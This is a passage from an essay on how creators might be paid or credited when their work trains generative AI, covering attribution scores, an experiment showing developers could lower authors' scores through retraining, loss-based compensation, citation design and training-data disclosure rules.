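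For each catalogue, the experiment used only one model trained without it, so the "true" contributions also include random variation between training runs. That may make the methods look worse than they are. The experiment also covers only the 475 tracks used to refine an existing model, so it can't measure what the original training recordings contributed. Having only 22 catalogues was favourable in one respect, though, because each had a fair chance of making a difference.

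This is a strong argument for fixed fees at present, but not for giving everybody the same fee. According to the theory in the same paper, a single contract for all creators first drives away those with the best alternatives, who tend to be musicians with a distinctive style and the hardest for the company to replace.

### When a lower score saves money

Zhang and colleagues also worry that creators could manipulate their own scores, so they want the company or an independent body to calculate them. An independent body doesn't prevent manipulation if the company has a reason to want the scores low. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested how a developer could change its payments without altering the authors' data, the attribution method or the audit.

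Researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular books whose copyright had expired. In each of five versions of the experiment, they treated 15 books as if their authors had to be paid and five as free. The model continued 200 prompts, and an attribution method ranked the training passages at five points in each continuation. The researchers split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-ranked passages at each point, and the developer kept any share assigned to the free books.

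Before any manipulation, the 15 authors received 72 cents of every dollar. Dividing the money equally by book would have given them 75 cents. Keating and colleagues then changed the model with ordinary further training, some of it combined with unlearning. The table shows the authors' share, how accurately the model predicted the next token in unseen passages from their books, and how often another language model could identify which book a continuation resembled.

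| | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy | Recognisable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| With weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| With stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

In the last row under TRAK, the worst-hit author's payment fell from about 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration with the *Star Wars* screenplay, George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 cents, even though the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star.

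The general reason is that both methods rely on gradients, which depend on how well the model has already learned a passage. Later training can change how well the model knows some books more than others, which shifts the scores even though the authors' work is at least as recognisable in the outputs as before.

Keating and colleagues conclude that such payment schemes reward companies for paying authors less. Their experiment supports this much more clearly for TRAK than for LoGra. The last version of the model also lost almost a third of its accuracy, which a company might not accept to save on royalties. The model was tiny, and the experiment gives no evidence that any company has done this. The result is still worrying because a developer could choose such training for legitimate reasons, so an auditor would find it hard to prove bad faith.

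The problem becomes much smaller if the total the developer pays doesn't depend on the attribution scores. Suppose the developer owes authors 20 per cent of its revenue regardless of the scores, which only determine how that sum is divided among them. Shifting credit to free books would then save the developer nothing. The scores could still favour some authors over others, but the developer would have less to gain from that.

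### Paying for losses

The economist Joshua Gans would drop the link between payment and contribution. Gans (2026) argues in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that developers can't negotiate over so much content, and that settling compensation afterwards can be better for society than either full copyright or none. He made this a proposal in his October 2026 essay *Permission to Learn*. As Brinsa (2026) describes it in *Involuntary Credit*, companies could train on anything without asking. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could claim lost profits, meaning what they would have earned if the AI had never existed, minus what they earn now.

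For example, a novelist who earns $28,000 in a year but would have earned $40,000 without the model has a loss of $12,000. She would be owed the full $12,000 if the threshold were $10,000, but nothing if it were $15,000.

Basing a novelist's payment on lost income has an advantage for blended outputs, because she doesn't need to show that the model would be any different without her books, which she probably couldn't do. She compares her income with what she would earn if the model didn't exist, and that difference can be large even if removing her books alone would not change the model. The "Tilly tax" on synthetic performers followed a similar logic.

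The same feature would leave many contributors unpaid. If the celebrity's photographs help a model generate faces and she works as much as before, she has no loss to claim. A threshold would also exclude people who each lose a little. If 10,000 illustrators lose $500 each, they lose $5 million together, but under a $10,000 threshold the developer owes them nothing.

Brinsa's main objection is the cost of proof. A novelist whose income has fallen must pay an expert to work out why before she receives any compensation. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed", but he avoids the difficulty in his formal model by assuming that everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is in use. In reality, the novelist's sales might have fallen because of a recession, a weak book or three competing AI services, and a court would have to separate their effects.

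The two halves of the proposal could also be adopted separately. American courts can rule that training is fair use, but the compensation would need a new law from Congress. Gans has submitted a brief in the copyright cases against OpenAI, and OpenAI has quoted it in support of fair use. If the courts agree and Congress does nothing, companies could train on creators' work without giving them any new claim to payment, though creators could still sue over outputs that copy their work.

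Gans's proposal is most convincing where negotiation is impossible, as with billions of pictures from the web, and much less convincing for record labels and publishers, who already sell licences. Gans supports licensing where bargaining can work, and Brinsa reasonably asks that the exception shrink as licensing markets grow.

### What creators want besides money

At the London Book Fair in March 2026, authors protested with a book called *Don't Steal This Book*, which contained only their names. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, describe it as one of many protests that year against AI training without authorisation. In a survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 90 per cent of writers said that authors should be compensated when their books are used to train generative AI.

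Some contributors want payment, while others mainly want credit. Wührl and colleagues note that a novelist may permit training only for a fee, while an academic may gladly let a system use her papers for free as long as it cites them. A flat payment can satisfy the novelist without anyone tracing outputs back to the novelist's work, but it doesn't help the academic build a reputation, because people still don't know which work is hers. The choir singers mostly wanted credit for their choir.

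Credit on the web also used to bring readers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe an old bargain in which creators supplied content and platforms sent them acknowledgement and traffic. They think AI has broken this bargain and that creators are responding by restricting access to their best work. If so, failing to credit creators eventually harms developers too, because they will have less good material to train on.

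### Negotiating who gets credit for what

Because people want different things, Wührl and colleagues propose negotiating credit separately for each use of a model, in three steps:

1. Identify the use and everyone it concerns, such as creators, publishers, AI companies and users.
2. Agree on what credit should achieve. In fact-checking, for example, creators may want exact quotations and a share of revenue, while users want short answers for free.
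3. Decide what earns credit, how to detect it and in what order to show the sources.

The parties can base credit on a work's resemblance to an output, its causal influence on that output, or its use in training. The choice determines who gets named. For a sentence about the Orkney ferry, resemblance would point to timetables that contain the same words, while influence may point to a page about a different harbour. If use alone is enough, everyone whose work is in the training set gets credit.

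When hundreds of sources qualify, Wührl and colleagues suggest preferring rare elements to common ones, older sources to newer ones, and sources whose context resembles that of the output. If too many remain, they suggest choosing by lottery. Under these rules, nobody gets credit for "the ferry leaves from", and the oldest page that names Scrabster is credited first. Preferring older sources also keeps credit for a photograph from going to a retouched copy instead of the original. But the oldest page isn't necessarily one that the model learned from.

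They illustrate the idea with an imagined writing assistant. All authors whose work is in its training data appear on a public list and receive a licence fee. If the assistant suggests a plot twist that closely resembles a rare one in somebody's novel, the user sees the author's name, and the author receives a tiny payment. If the user adopts the twist, the author gets a somewhat larger one. Nobody has built this, and it would need much better tools for recognising plots and characters than exist now. It would also pay most to authors whose ideas are recognisable in its suggestions. An author whose sentences helped the model learn to write dialogue would get only a place on the list and her share of the licence fee.

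The framework doesn't give the parties equal power. Wührl and colleagues expect that outcomes will often reflect this imbalance, and that weaker groups will have to organise and negotiate again.

### Crediting sources

Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, argues in *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI systems can give far more credit than they do. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, who wrote it, reject the idea that the technology makes missing credit unavoidable. They cite a study in which more than 30 per cent of answers from leading language models with web search gave no source. Those systems had access to the documents, so better design could fix much of the problem.

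Anthropic's Claude and the small models from Pleias cite their sources in different ways. Claude divides the documents it retrieves into numbered pieces and attaches the numbers to the claims they support. Its citation feature can then copy the passage into the answer, so the quotation is exact. The Pleias models write the answer and the supporting quotation together, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that the quotation matches the source. Neither method usually supplies all four details that Creative Commons recommends giving for each work: title, author, source and licence.

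Neither method helps people whose work was only in the training data. A developer can still credit them all at once by publishing what it trained on.

### Public lists of training data

Under the European Commission's template for the summaries that the AI Act requires, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. For scraped data, they list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content they took, though small companies can list fewer. A photographer may therefore learn that a developer scraped the newspaper that published her portrait of the celebrity, but not whether it took that portrait. Her own small website will probably not be on the list.

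A California bill, A.B. 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin, writing on Techdirt for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says nobody could comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and some owners register works without depositing a copy that the public can see. A developer often can't tell whether a picture from the web is registered.

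That is a good objection to making developers determine who owns each file, but a weaker one to making them disclose the files. A developer that kept records could publish the addresses or fingerprints of its files and let owners search for their own works, though the celebrity could search only for pictures she knows about.

In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for a presumption that a developer has used a protected work if the developer doesn't meet its transparency obligations. To rebut this, the developer would have to show what it did train on. Such a rule would help authors like Richard Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* leaves little trace in a model's outputs. The rule would settle only whether a work was used, and a court or a contract would still have to determine the payment.

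### What a contributor could be told

A payment slip or a credit line should report what somebody checked, and shouldn't present a rule for dividing money as a discovery about the model. These are the most specific statements that each arrangement could truthfully send, with invented amounts where no real ones exist:

| Arrangement | Message to the contributor |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | "We trained this model on your book and paid you $2,500. We didn't measure what the book contributed." |
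| Equal shares | "Your recordings were in the training set. You are one of 100,000 people sharing $60 million, so you receive $600." |
| Shares by popularity | "Your songs had 0.01 per cent of the streams we counted, so you receive 0.01 per cent of the pool." |
| Shapley value | "We trained small models on every combination of four catalogues. On average, adding yours accounted for 30 per cent of the final test score." |
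| Royalty by score | "Our method attributed $1,000 more than usual to your catalogue this month. Its scores are mostly noise, so you receive only $24 of that." |
| Compensation for losses | "A court estimates that you earned $12,000 less than you would have if this model had never existed." |
| Credit for a source the system looked up | "The system retrieved your timetable before answering, and the answer quotes this line from it." |
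| List of contributors | "Your photograph was in the training set." |
| Summary under the AI Act | "We collected data from a website that has published your photograph." |

If a developer gives 100,000 contributors equal shares in a portrait, the celebrity's share is 0.001 per cent. That figure doesn't show how much of the portrait she made, because it depends only on the number of contributors. It would be the same if the model had learned nothing from her photographs.
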